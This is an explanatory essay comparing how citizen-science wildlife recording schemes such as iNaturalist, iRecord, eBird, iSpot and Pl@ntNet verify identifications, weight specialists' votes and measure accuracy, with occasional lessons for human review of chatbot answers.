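The iRecord team gives each verifier a filter based on their expertise and region, so that the right records appear in their list, as iRecord explains. Large recording schemes often have a verifier for each county, while a small one may have a single expert for the whole country. Unlike an eBird reviewer, the verifier gets the unflagged records as well. They can ask the recorder a question or email another expert before deciding. iRecord's *Verification and record checks* lists the possible outcomes:

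| Main status | More detailed status | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Correct | The verifier has confirmed the species, usually from a photo or specimen |
| Accepted | Considered correct | The verifier has seen no photo or specimen, but the species, date, place and recorder make the record very likely |
| Not accepted | Unable to verify | The record is probably wrong, or the evidence is too poor to confirm it |
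| Not accepted | Incorrect | The verifier has confirmed that the name or another part of the record is wrong |
| Unconfirmed | Plausible | The record could be right, but a misidentification is also possible |
| Unconfirmed | Not reviewed | The verifier has not looked at it or has not decided |

If the photo of the fly doesn't show the features that separate A from B, the verifier might choose "Plausible" or "Unable to verify". Unlike a plain yes or no, these labels let anyone using the data later distinguish a mistake from a poor photo, and a species the verifier saw from one they took on trust. Some verifiers use only the three main terms, though, so their records lack these distinctions.

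Checking every record takes time, so verifiers also take shortcuts. They can accept records of common, easily identified birds in bulk when they trust the recorders. A verifier with many photos can sort them by species and check one species at a time.

Some of the rules were out of date, some species groups had no rules, and a rule could flag a caterpillar for appearing outside the adult butterfly's flight season. According to the Biological Records Centre's *Record Cleaner* page in April 2025, a separate online version of the tool was applying some season rules backwards. For certain overwintering species, mainly birds and moths, it flagged records with the right dates and passed ones with the wrong dates. An iRecord verifier might still notice a moth recorded in the wrong month, because verifiers also see unflagged records, but experts who saw only flagged records would have no chance to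 notice it.

### What other schemes do

Most schemes rely on experts. Baker, Drury and colleagues (2021), in *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, reviewed 259 citizen-science schemes that had contributed to published ecological research. They found out how 142 of them checked their records:

| Method | Schemes |
|---|---|
| Experts | 118 |
| Agreement among participants | 24 |
| Automatic checks | 14 |

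The numbers add up to more than 142 because some schemes used several methods. Every scheme with automatic checks also used another method, most often experts. The sample leaves out schemes that never appeared in published research and leans towards those that operate in English, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues argue that experts won't be able to keep up with checking every record as the number of records grows. They propose a hierarchy in which automatic checks or agreement among participants deal with most records, and experts check those that these methods flag or can't settle. Experts would also check records of species that are new to the scheme, rare, invasive or outside their usual range or habitat. eBird already works much like this. iRecord has the automatic checks but still sends ordinary records to verifiers. iNaturalist uses agreement among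 participants but has no final stage at which an expert decides, so other participants can outvote a specialist who is right.

The proposal came from a review of existing schemes, not a trial. Automatic checks can treat a real sighting as a mistake when a species is spreading into new areas. Agreement among participants works best for species that the public recognises and can photograph well, which rules out many rarely recorded species.

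Baker (2024) later tested some of these ideas in a doctoral thesis with the same main title. One part used statistical models that learned from past mistakes which species people tend to confuse, then added information about where and when each species is likely to occur. This information improved results for MammalWeb, a project in which volunteers identify mammals in camera-trap images. For beetles and flies on iRecord, data on past mistakes helped, but adding place and date made little difference. This is evidence against relying on an eBird-style filter for insects. The fly on the windowsill is in a normal place at a normal time, but it is worth checking because people often confuse its species with another.

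Baker also found that people's original identifications were generally at least 90% correct, and asked whether schemes need to verify every record. In simulations with British butterflies, mistakes did little harm to estimates for widespread species but tended to make small ranges look too large. This supports saving expert time for rare species, provided the system can pick out those records.

### Pull and push routing

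iNaturalist mostly uses pull routing, in which specialists choose what to look at. eBird and iRecord use push routing, in which the system sends work to people who have taken on responsibility for it. Tagging is a kind of push that iNaturalist users do by hand.

Pull routing suits volunteers because they can work on the organisms they like, whenever they like. The site doesn't have to know who its specialists are, and someone on another continent can identify a fly without applying for a role. Push routing requires someone to recruit and appoint reviewers first, but it makes somebody responsible for the dull records as well as the interesting ones. A specialist's decision also stands without four other votes, so nobody can outvote a reviewer who makes a mistake.

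Neither kind works for a group that no specialist has taken on. In *Etiquette/Method for Finding Identifiers?*, someone who had used iNaturalist for two years complained that their area lacked experts on groups ranging from fungi and lichens to evening primroses. Many of this user's records had stuck at genus, and the user couldn't tell whether the photos lacked a necessary detail or nobody had looked at them yet. On iRecord, a group may have no recording scheme, its scheme may not use the site, or its verifier may work through records only once or twice a year. The people who run iRecord can at least see which groups have no verifier and try to recruit one, whereas on iNaturalist a group with no specialist is hard to tell from one whose specialist is temporarily away.

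A wrong first label causes trouble on both iNaturalist and iRecord because the name on a record determines who sees it. If the photographer calls the blowfly a hoverfly, iNaturalist users who look through hoverflies will find it, and iRecord will send it to the hoverfly verifier if there is one. They may realise that it isn't a hoverfly, but someone still has to get it to a person who knows blowflies. An iRecord verifier can email a colleague. On iNaturalist, the record has to move from broad groups to narrower ones again, now with a wrong identification counting against the right one. The photographer can also reject the community's decision and keep the name "hoverfly" on display. The record then stays among the hoverflies and can't become Research Grade unless the community agrees on that name.

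Plausible errors are the hardest to catch, because nothing prompts anyone to check them. On iNaturalist, two people who both mistake one species for another can give a record Research Grade, which removes it from the records that need identification. A specialist will then find the error only by rechecking records that are supposedly finished. On iRecord, a verifier who accepts a batch of common species can accept an occasional misidentification with it.

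Suppose the birder in Lubbock sees a Common Raven but reports it to eBird as a Chihuahuan Raven. One Chihuahuan Raven is within the limit of ten, so the filter accepts the record without sending it to a reviewer. If there is a photo, anyone who submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year can report it as misidentified, which sends the record to the local reviewer. Without a photo or a recording, even a raven expert who came across the record could not tell that it was wrong.

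## How a system works out who is a specialist

To send a record to a specialist, or give a specialist's vote extra weight, someone has to work out who the specialists are. iRecord's team does this by hand when it sets up verifiers, while iNaturalist counts everyone's vote equally. Other systems identify specialists by their credentials, by whether trusted members vouch for them, by how often others have agreed with them, or by how they do on test questions with known answers.

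### Credentials and appointment

iSpot is a wildlife identification site created at the Open University in Britain. Its staff give some members a "knowledgeable" badge. In the forum thread *Knowledgeable badge*, the person who hands out the badges explains that nobody needs a formal qualification, but there has to be some evidence, such as a nomination from another member or the word of an outside society.

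The same person holds the badge for fungi and lichens, but knows little about lichens and leaves most of them alone. Hardly anyone knows the whole category that a badge covers, so iSpot relies on badge holders to stay within their limits. Formal qualifications have the same weakness, as the GPQA experts' mistakes in their own fields showed.

Still, appointing specialists works before a site has any data, and for subjects that only one person knows. iSpot couldn't have started without appointed specialists, because its reputation scores depend on agreement from people who already have a reputation.

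### Track record on iNaturalist

To measure the accuracy of its records, iNaturalist needed qualified people to re-check them. Under the rule it explained in January 2024, anyone with at least three "improving" identifications of a taxon counted as qualified for that taxon. An improving identification is the first suggestion of a taxon that the community later agrees with.

Suppose one person labels a photo "butterflies", a second labels it "Red Admiral", and a third agrees with the second. The first person earns one improving identification for butterflies. The second earns one for butterflies and one for Red Admiral. The third earns none, because they only repeated a name.

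For the first experiment, iNaturalist used this rule to pick 1,219 people for a sample of 1,000 records, aiming for five people per record. One user thought three was a low threshold. The rule also didn't account for geography, so a Canadian who had never identified that group in India was sent a record from there. For some records, nobody on the site qualified.

The rule is also circular, because it uses the community's opinion to decide who is fit to check the community's opinion. Suppose people often mistake fly species A for the better-known species B. Someone who is first to call three of these flies B, and gets agreement each time, counts as qualified to check B. A specialist who correctly calls them A but is outvoted gets no credit. A specialist in a very obscure genus may get no credit even if no one disagrees, because nobody else knows enough to agree.

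An earlier experiment did find that track records carry information. iNaturalist compared about 3,000 records with experts' identifications. It counted improving identifications as "wins" and names that the community rejected as "fails", then added up the past wins and fails in that taxon for everyone who had identified the record:

| Combined history of the identifiers | Estimated chance that the record is right |
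|---|---|
| No wins, no fails | 96% |
| 200 wins, no fails | 99% |
| 10 wins, 10 fails | 62% |

Fails were a strong warning sign on average, but one user pointed out that an expert who corrects a common mistake also gets fails. The experiment can't show how often that happens with rare species, where it matters most.

### Weighted votes on iSpot and Pl@ntNet

iSpot gives everyone a separate reputation in each of eight groups, such as birds, plants and invertebrates. Silvertown, Harvey and colleagues (2015), in *Crowdsourcing the identification of organisms*, describe how it works. If Brian names Alice's butterfly and Carol agrees, the software adds together Brian's and Carol's reputations for invertebrates. If the total passes a threshold, the name becomes the "Likely ID". When several names pass, the one with the most weight wins. Brian's reputation then rises by up to one point, depending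 on Carol's. Agreement from a beginner is worth very little, so creating fake accounts to agree with yourself achieves almost nothing.

iSpot came to depend less on the experts staff had appointed. They contributed to 60% of identifications in early 2010 and about 40% four years later, while the share of records that got a name held steady. Experts on iRecord checked a sample of iSpot's records and confirmed 94% of the plant records and 92% of the moth records. Silvertown and colleagues also report that the reputation system improved accuracy in 57% of the disputes they analysed, but they treated the winning name as the right one, so that figure doesn't measure how often the system chose correctly.

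Eight groups are too few to identify a specialist. An expert on beetles has the same weight when identifying starfish, because both are invertebrates. Reputation earned on Britain's flora, with fewer than 2,000 species, counts equally in South Africa, which has 22,000. Silvertown and colleagues think the system works anyway because experts tend to stick to what they know. When an expert doesn't, the error can be hard to correct. In the forum thread *Likely ID algorithm*, a user recalled a photo of a dab, a kind of flatfish, where eight people couldn't overturn one expert's identification. Another user had tried to help but had no reputation in fish.

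Pl@ntNet, an app for identifying plants, measures expertise by the number of species a person has named correctly. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, set out the method. Everyone starts with the same weight, and the software takes a weighted vote on every record. It counts how many species each person got right according to those votes, gives each person a new weight, and repeats the process until the results settle. If *n* is the number of species, the formula is:

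weight = √*n* − *n*^0.2 + 0.74

| Species named correctly | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 8.23 |
| 1,000 | 28.4 |

A name becomes valid if the people who chose it have a combined weight of at least 2 and at least 70% of all the weight on that record. Someone with eight species can therefore validate a record alone. A name chosen by someone with 100 species stays valid even if four newcomers all vote for another name. Twelve newcomers would be needed to outvote that person.

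Lefort and colleagues tested this on 6.7 million records from south-western Europe. They treated the answers of 98 known botanists as correct, which gave them 26,811 records to score. Pl@ntNet's method matched the botanists on 99% of these, against 97% for a simple majority vote. The difference looks small partly because more than a third of the test records had only one vote, the botanist's own, so a majority vote couldn't get them wrong. On the 1,263 records where people disagreed, Pl@ntNet's method recovered almost 90% of the species the botanists had named, against 71% for majority voting. A version of iNaturalist's two-thirds rule recovered only 41%, largely because it left many records undecided.

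The votes that each method combined included the botanists' own. The test is therefore useful for showing that the method gives weight to known experts, but it is weaker evidence of how the method performs on records that no expert has seen.

Pl@ntNet gives more weight to people who have named more species, but a specialist may have named very few. Someone who has named all five species in a difficult genus, and nothing else, gets a weight of 1.6, which is too low to validate a record alone. A user who has named 100 common garden plants has five times that weight, even on records of that genus. Pl@ntNet also counts a species named in someone else's photo as only a tenth of one found in the field, so a person who only checks other people's records needs about 80 species to reach a weight of 2.

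### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The classic way to weigh votes comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 wanted to estimate patients' true answers from recorded ones. Their model gives each person a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. For two fly species, it contains the chance that this person calls an A "A", calls an A "B", and so on. Nobody knows these rates or the true answers at the start, so the method estimates each from the other:

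1. Guess the answer for every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate each person's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to work out how likely each possible answer is for every item, so that reliable people count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This works well if people make different mistakes. Reliable people then agree with each other more often than unreliable people do, and gain influence with each round. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the key assumption is that people's responses are independent of each other for a given true answer.

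If people share a misconception, the method can rate the wrong people as the most accurate. Imagine three people voting on 20 flies, ten of species A and ten of species B. Two have never heard of species A and call every fly B. The third is a specialist and gets all 20 right. The majority vote in step 1 labels every fly B. Measured against those labels in step 2, the two generalists score 100% and the specialist scores 50%, the same as guessing. Step 3 produces the same labels again, so the method stops with those scores.

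### Hiding test questions among the real ones

Questions with known answers solve this circular problem. Space Warps, a project on the volunteer research site Zooniverse, asks people to find gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant object into arcs or multiple images. In its first search, about 37,000 volunteers went through some 430,000 images (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015, *Space Warps*).

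The team hid test images among the others. Some tests were real images with a simulated lens added, and the rest were images that experts had checked and found to contain no lens. Tests made up about two in five of a newcomer's images, falling to one in ten as the volunteer gained experience, and volunteers learned straight away whether they had got each one right. The software used the results to estimate how often each volunteer marked a lens when there was one and how often they left an image unmarked when there wasn't.

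Each vote on a real image then changed the odds that it contained a lens. When a volunteer marked one, the software used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of marking a real lens ÷ chance of marking an empty image)

Lenses are so rare that every image started with odds of about 1 to 5,000 of containing one. A vote for a lens from a volunteer who marks 90% of lenses and 10% of empty images multiplies those odds by nine. One such vote still leaves the probability below 0.2%, and it takes six in a row to pass the project's 95% threshold. A newcomer starts with both rates set at 50%, so their vote doesn't change the odds. Someone who was always wrong would be as useful as someone who was always right, because the software would learn to count each of their answers as evidence for the opposite.

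The system found about 90% of the simulated lenses, with very few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues reran the analysis with equal weights, it never reached 80%, or 60% in a second stage with harder test images. This is good evidence that weighting matters most on hard cases, although the team had chosen fairly visible simulated lenses and expected to miss more real ones. *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1). Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration* (2026) applies the same method to images from the Euclid space telescope.

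Santos-Fernandez, Vercelloni and colleagues (2023) also tested paid workers this way. In *Increasing trust in new data sources*, they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label points in photos of the Great Barrier Reef. To qualify, workers had to label at least three of five test points correctly, choosing from five categories. The pass rate would be about 6% for someone guessing at random and 50% for someone who is right half the time, so a test this short keeps out most guessers but doesn't identify experts.

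The researchers compared workers' answers with those of reef scientists, allowing for how hard each point was, and found that about 50 images were enough to sort people into ability groups. One worker who reported diving experience was in the top group but wasn't its best performer.

### One specialist against three other voters

The same calculation can settle the argument over the fly on the windowsill. Suppose the fly is either species A or species B, and both are equally common there. A specialist says A and three other people say B. In past tests, the specialist named either species correctly 95% of the time, and the others were each correct 60% of the time.

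The specialist's vote multiplies the odds of A by 95 ÷ 5 = 19. Each of the other three votes divides them by 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, so together they divide them by about 3.4. The odds end up at 5.6 to 1, an 85% chance that the fly is an A, as the specialist said. iNaturalist's formula would instead have given B, with a score of 3/4.

The result depends heavily on the details:

| Change to the example | Chance that the fly is species A |
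|---|---|
| No change | 85% |
| The three others are right 75% of the time | 41% |
| Species B is ten times as common as species A | 36% |
| The three others copied the same suggestion from an app, so they count as one vote | 93% |
| The specialist has seen only five test flies of each species and named them all correctly | 64% |

The last row uses a safeguard from Space Warps, which starts everyone's record with one right and one wrong answer. A score of five out of five then becomes six out of seven, or 86%.

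It is sensible to doubt reports of rare species but, as the third row shows, this means that a specialist needs an even better record to be believed. At 99% accuracy, the chance of A in that row would rise from 36% to 75%. Proving such accuracy would take at least 300 test questions, and nobody has that many on *Thaspium*. Someone who is wrong 1% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake, so even a perfect score only just rules out a higher error rate with reasonable confidence.

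### Why rare subjects defeat these methods

A full Dawid–Skene model needs an error rate for every pair of species a person might confuse. Pl@ntNet's European data covers 11,425 species, so the model needs about 130 million rates per person. Lefort and colleagues put the total for all 823,251 users at around 10^14 rates, and they had only nine million votes to estimate them from.

*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes several simpler versions. The simplest gives each person a single accuracy figure, which requires far less data but treats a fly specialist as equally reliable on flies and mosses.

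There are also too few voters per record. Pl@ntNet's records have about 1.3 votes each, whereas Space Warps typically needed around ten to settle an image. When a record has only one vote, there is no agreement or disagreement to learn from. *Crowdsourcing Without a Crowd* (Siddharthan, Lambin and colleagues) describes a model designed to work with few voters, but tests it on bumblebees, with only 22 possible species.

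Extra voters may not help. If each person has a 40% chance of choosing correctly between two names, a majority vote among three people is right 35% of the time, and a vote among eleven only 25%. According to Santos-Fernandez and colleagues, this is why majority voting does badly on hard images, where only the experts are likely to be right and beginners can outvote them. Scoring people by how often they agree with the majority makes this problem worse. Lefort and colleagues rejected that approach because it would have given botanical experts less weight than the average user.

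### Borrowing evidence from related subjects

One remedy is to assume that people who are good at one subject are probably good at similar ones. Wang, Lauha and Dunson (2024), in *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies*, tried this on Finnish bird recordings, for which 46 birdwatchers had supplied only about 3% of the possible labels. One of their models gives each person an overall skill level and lets their skill with each species vary around it. When there are few labels for a species, the estimate of a person's skill with it stays close to their overall level, then moves away as evidence accumulates.

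In simulations where people's skills differed between species, this worked better than a single skill level per person, especially when labels were scarce. The real recordings gave a less encouraging result. Wang and colleagues asked an experienced ornithologist to label 115 difficult clips, then measured how often each method would rate a bird that was present above one that was absent:

| Method | Score |
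|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.849 |
| One skill level per person | 0.905 |
| Skill varies by species | 0.903 |
| Skill varies by species, and the model also learns which species occur together | 0.881 |

Weighting people clearly helped, but estimating their skill species by species did not improve this score further, and the most flexible model did worse than the simple ones. The species-by-species models also tended to give lower ratings to people who knew many species but had labelled few clips, which could easily be true of busy specialists.

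Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2018), in *Lean Multiclass Crowdsourcing*, built a method that can use the tree of life, so answers at different levels, such as "blowfly" and "*Lucilia*", can both count. It can also account for people seeing earlier votes before casting their own, as they do on iNaturalist. In two real applications, the method needed up to 5.4 times fewer labels than majority voting and cut the remaining errors by up to 90%.

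All pooling depends on choosing subjects where skill in one carries over to another. A person who knows one genus of blowflies probably does better than average on a related genus, but iSpot's lichen problem shows how easily that assumption can fail.

### Test questions written by specialists

The other remedy is to create more known answers. Space Warps could make thousands of test images because astronomers know how a lens should look. For AI outputs, a specialist could similarly plant a realistic mistake in a correct answer, such as swapping the hairs of the two *Thaspium* species. Reviewers would see the altered answer among ordinary outputs without knowing it was a test.

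*Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) reports that advance information about workers' skills improved accuracy by up to 15% on dog breeds, where the categories were hard to tell apart, but hardly at all on commercial products. Such information could come from test questions.

But somebody has to choose the specialist who writes the questions, so the system still relies on appointment. Lefort and colleagues found some of their botanists by asking known experts to name others. If only one person knows a subject, nobody else can write a test for them, and passing their own test would prove nothing. Planted mistakes may also differ from the ones a model makes, so a reviewer could become good at spotting planted mistakes and still miss real ones.

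### What an AI developer would have to record

A company that keeps only the final verdict on each output can't use any of these methods later. It would need a history for each reviewer:

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The narrow subject of each output and the broader fields it belongs to | Estimating skill by subject and borrowing evidence from related ones |
| Every reviewer's own verdict, including "I can't tell" | Comparing reviewers with each other and learning where their knowledge ends |
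| Whether the reviewer had seen anyone else's verdict, or an AI grader's | Avoiding counting a copied opinion as independent evidence |
| Results on test outputs, with correct and faulty ones kept separate | Estimating how often the reviewer misses errors and raises false alarms |
| Who vouched for the reviewer, and on which subject | Giving a new specialist some weight before there is any history |
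| The date of each judgement | Noticing when a reviewer improves or gets careless |

The system has to score reviewers separately on correct and incorrect outputs because overall accuracy can mislead. If 90% of outputs are correct, a reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time and catches no errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors but wrongly rejects 12% of the correct outputs is right only 87% of the time but is far more useful.

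The dates of people's answers matter because people learn. The coral workers' chance of labelling a point correctly rose by about 12% by their fifteenth day on the task. iSpot's reputation scores can only go up, so they can't show that someone has become careless.

A company may also want an AI grader to vote alongside its reviewers. Lefort and colleagues considered treating Pl@ntNet's image-recognition model as an ordinary user. But the model could name so many species that it outweighed the human users, and its next version would have learned mostly from the current one's answers. They got better results when they capped the model's weight at 1.7, too little to validate a record alone, and counted its vote only when its confidence was at least 70%.

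## How accurate the result is, and where people run short

Whatever the voting rule, people who use the records need to know how often the final name is right. iNaturalist made an early estimate in 2017 by comparing records with experts' identifications. According to its *10016 identification quality experiment update*, 92% of the records in the sample had the right name, assuming the experts made no mistakes. Between January 2024 and early 2026, iNaturalist ran six more rounds, called Observation Accuracy Experiments, each on a random sample.

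### Six rounds of re-checking

In each round, iNaturalist sends the sampled records to validators, who are people with a track record in the taxon. They add the most precise name they can. If that name matches the existing one or is more precise, the record counts as correct. If they choose a different branch of the tree of life, or say that the existing name is more precise than the photo allows, the record counts as incorrect. The rest are uncertain, because the validators disagreed, could confirm only a broader group, or never looked.

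| Experiment | Date | Records sampled | Where validators needed a track record | Research Grade records correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | January 2024 | 1,000 | Anywhere | 95% |
| 0.2 | February 2024 | 1,000 | Same continent | 97% |
| 0.3 | March 2024 | 10,000 | Same continent | 95% |
| 0.4 | May 2024 | 10,000 | Same country, where possible | 95% |
| 0.5 | December 2025 | 10,000 | Same country | 91% |

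iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* gives the details of the first experiment. The 887 people who took part re-checked 96% of the sample, with about four people looking at each record. Of the 534 Research Grade records, 13 were incorrect and 14 uncertain. Eight of the 13 had simply the wrong name. Three had a name more precise than the photo could support, and two combined photos of different organisms in a single record. iNaturalist later estimated that the whole site had about 350,000 records of that last kind, and gave users a way to flag them.

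A site could score 100% on accuracy by labelling every beetle "animal", so iNaturalist also measures precision, which is one divided by the number of species the name could cover. A record labelled with a genus of four species scores 25%. In the first experiment, precision averaged 99% for Research Grade records and 73% for the whole sample. A company scoring a chatbot would need a similar measure, because an answer such as "these two plants differ in their leaves and hairs" is true of many pairs of plants.

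Records still waiting for an agreed name did worse than Research Grade ones. In the second experiment, iNaturalist put their accuracy at 79%.

The drop to 91% in the fifth experiment probably came from a shortage of validators. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.5* (2025) reports that only 1% of Research Grade records were incorrect, much as before, but 8% were uncertain, compared with about 3% in earlier rounds. Staff had contacted about 1,000 fewer people, and 60% of the people they contacted took part. The score counts a record as accurate only if somebody confirmed it, so it falls when there are too few validators.

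iNaturalist says that many of the roughly 450 uncertain records are almost certainly correct and just never reached a suitable validator. That is reasonable for the many, but records that are hard to find a validator for are unlikely to be typical. The validators found 76 incorrect Research Grade records. If a fifth of the uncertain ones were also wrong, that would add 90 more, and the real error rate would be about 3%.

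Even 3% is a good result for volunteers working from photos. Accuracy matters outside iNaturalist too, because the site passes only Research Grade records to GBIF, the main international database of where species live. *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, by Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, still tells researchers to check identifications themselves, since the Research Grade label doesn't guarantee a correct name.

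### The same figures for rare species

A random sample of iNaturalist records consists mostly of common species. In the first experiment, the typical record belonged to a taxon with about 16,000 records. iNaturalist staff said that mallards, monarch butterflies and other easily identified species have an outsized effect on the average. One user judged nine of the 12 African animal species in that sample to be practically unmistakable.

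For less common groups, the samples soon become too small to tell much:

| Research Grade records | Number checked | Share correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, experiments 0.1 and 0.2 | 1,109 | 96% | 94–97% |
| Fungi, experiments 0.1 and 0.2 | 19 | 95% | 74–100% |
| Rare African insects, experiments 0.1 and 0.2 | 5 | 60% | 15–95% |
| Rare North American insects, all five experiments | 74 | 76% | 64–85% |

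The confidence interval is the range of true accuracies that fit the sample reasonably well. For rare African insects, it extends from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

The third experiment, with 10,000 records, was the first to show clear signs of a weak group. iNaturalist estimated that 81% of records of common European fungi were accurate, with an interval from 68% to 91%, so the true figure was almost certainly below 95%. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) pooled 12,464 Research Grade records from four experiments, but the samples for all the rare groups were still too small.

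The best evidence here on rare subjects is a December 2025 figure for rare North American insects. About a quarter of those records did not count as correct, compared with one in 20 overall. Some of that quarter are uncertain rather than wrong. After the first experiment, staff suspected that rare taxa scored lower mainly because validators couldn't settle on an identification. In both cases, the records carried the site's quality label even though nobody had confirmed the names.

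The sixth experiment had similar results. Users discussing it in the forum thread *Accuracy Experiment* report that accuracy was lowest for taxa with 100 or fewer records and highest for those with more than 100,000. Accuracy was again low for fungi and protozoa. The thread began because someone noticed that recent records were less accurate than old ones. Another user gave a likely explanation, which is that people have had longer to correct the old records.

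Enlarging a random sample is a very inefficient way to measure accuracy on rare taxa. Rare insects from North America make up about one in 250 of the Research Grade records that validators have checked. To estimate how accurately they are identified to within three percentage points, iNaturalist would need about 780 of these records, and it would have to sample some 195,000 Research Grade records to get that many. With four validators per record, that means 780,000 re-identifications, mostly of common species such as mallards. A sample drawn only from rare North American insects would need just the 780 records. iNaturalist reached the same conclusion in 2024 and said it would probably have to target rare taxa.

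A user suggested a compromise in which taxa appear in proportion to the square root of their number of records, so a group with 10,000 times as many records would appear 100 times as often. A company could sample its chatbot's answers the same way after sorting them by subject.

### Who checked the checkers

iNaturalist assumes in its design that the validators are right. In support of this, it points out that they seldom contradicted each other: they disagreed about 1.6% of records in the first experiment and 1.2% in the second. It also argues that their mistakes could lower the accuracy estimate as easily as raise it.

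There are two reasons to doubt that. The first is that validators could see all the earlier identifications, including each other's. The 2017 plan had experts identify records without seeing anyone else's answers, but the later experiments used the site's ordinary identification page. Someone who half-recognises a moth and sees that three people have already called it the same thing may well agree. That kind of mistake always raises the estimate and makes validators look more consistent than they are.

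One user replied that experts in museums can read the old labels on a specimen, and nobody thinks less of their work for it. Earlier opinions often contain useful information, so this is a fair defence of how experts normally work, but a weaker one of an experiment meant to measure how often those opinions are wrong. Another user proposed testing this directly by having one group identify difficult species with the earlier names and the software's suggestions hidden, while a second group saw everything. Comparing their answers would show how much people follow the existing names and suggestions.

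The other problem is that iNaturalist chooses validators by the name a record already carries, which is the name they are supposed to check. A fly of species A mislabelled as B therefore goes to people who have identified B. A user commenting on the third experiment raised this and suggested choosing validators by genus, so that people who know A would also see the fly.

Location causes a similar mismatch. In *Add geographical boundaries for accuracy experiments (Experiment 0.6)*, a user from Tasmania explained that several genera have only a few species there, so local people can name them easily. The software then treats those people as experts on the genus and sends them records from the Australian mainland, where the genus has many more species. On every record this user received, about half a dozen Tasmanians had agreed that they couldn't get beyond the genus. They were right to say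 so, but the records still had no species identification.

Limiting people to their home region would exclude some experts. A user in the same discussion mentioned an expert on Australian rushes who lives in the Netherlands.

### When two votes are worth one

In a March 2017 message titled *obs jakob and wouter have ID'd*, Loarie, then co-director of iNaturalist, set out the usual case for trusting agreement among experts. Loarie supposed that three experts each get 3% of records wrong, which makes the chance that all three are wrong about the same record 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03, or about one in 37,000.

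Like the Dawid–Skene method, this calculation assumes that people's mistakes are independent. If one record in 100 shows a look-alike that fools everybody, all three experts will be wrong together at least once in 100 records, which is 370 times as often as the calculation predicts.

Recognition software makes such shared errors easy. Suppose that two people look at 100 photos of flies, each showing either species A or species B, and that each person is right 80% of the time:

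| | They judge separately | They both accept the app's suggestion, which is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on the right name | 64 | 80 |
| They agree on the wrong name | 4 | 20 |
| They disagree | 32 | 0 |
| Share of agreed names that are right | 94% | 80% |

When the two people judge separately, their disagreements hold back 32 doubtful records, and few mistakes get through. When they both follow the app, every record gets two matching votes and could become Research Grade, including 20 with the wrong name. The second vote then makes a record look checked without catching any errors. The rate of agreement is a misleading measure of quality here, because it is higher when both people follow the app, even though five times as many errors get through.

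The risk of misidentification is greatest for species the model wasn't trained on. Loarie (2026) reports in *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* that iNaturalist's model covers 112,613 taxa, and that a taxon is added once it has around 100 photos and 60 records. If fly species A has only 20 records, the model can't suggest it and will probably suggest a similar species, B. If 5% of these flies are A and the rest are B, people who accept the suggestion will be right 95% of the time but will misname every A. Those errors also keep A's record count down, which delays its addition to the model.

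iNaturalist could easily miss this when it tests a new model. It uses 1,000 random Research Grade records per group that the model has not seen in training. If volunteers had earlier accepted a wrong suggestion, the new model scores a point for repeating it. Corrections by specialists do feed back into the system, and iNaturalist sometimes removes a taxon from the model after the community has fixed its misidentified records. But that depends on a specialist rechecking records that already look finished.

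How often people agree on a machine's mistake is still an open question. *From citizen to scientist*, a study of 300 iNaturalist records of ants from the Balearic Islands, comes fairly close to answering it. Experts confirmed 70% of the names at species level, 91% at genus level and 99% at family level. The software's suggestions worked well for species that people often record but poorly for those with few records, where copying them would do harm. However, the study doesn't separate people who copied a suggestion from people who reached the same name themselves.

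The study also found that the final name was more likely to be right when somebody gave a precise identification early on. Perhaps people who can quickly name an ant to species tend to know ants. Or perhaps later voters follow the first precise name they see, which helps when it is right. This matters whenever a second reviewer sees the first one's verdict, because their agreement may reflect copying rather than knowledge. Two raters who each check a chatbot's answer by asking the same other chatbot would be an extreme case, since both verdicts would come from one source.

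### A few thousand people

Identifying an uncertain record usually takes someone who knows the group, and few people do. In January 2022, iNaturalist had 2.5 million users, but 92% of them only uploaded their own records, leaving about 200,000 who identified anything for others. Campbell and colleagues (2023) found that the top 1% of these identifiers, about 2,000 people, made 75% of all identifications. The most specialised quarter of identifiers made 84%.

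So specialists make most of the identifications on iNaturalist, including many of the easy ones. That is encouraging for accuracy because a typical identification comes from someone with a lot of practice, but it makes the system fragile. If those 2,000 people divided the taxa in iNaturalist's current model evenly, each would cover 56. In reality, many know the same popular birds and butterflies, and an obscure genus may depend on one person.

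The accuracy experiments incidentally tested whether such people will help when someone brings them suitable records. In the first round, 72% of the people iNaturalist contacted took part, and more than 2,750 people took part in the third. Some records got a second opinion after years of waiting. One validator in the fourth round dealt with 125 records, including a surf scoter, a kind of sea duck, that had waited two years. A validator in the third round re-identified a salamander as a species that, based on a quick search, nobody seemed to have recorded in Mexico before. Another participant asked for a permanent page of records matched to their history.

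This is decent evidence for push routing, although people may respond more readily to an occasional experiment than to a permanent queue. Poor matching also quickly makes people less willing to help. One validator spent five hours on 108 records and then asked iNaturalist not to send any more. Many of the records came from places where the validator would never normally identify plants, such as Mexico, California and Arkansas.

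### A four-hour median and a growing backlog

Judging by speed, iNaturalist seems to have plenty of people. Campbell and colleagues report that the median time for a record to reach Research Grade fell from over a year in 2011 to about four hours in 2021. That is a big improvement for someone who wants to identify a common butterfly they photographed.

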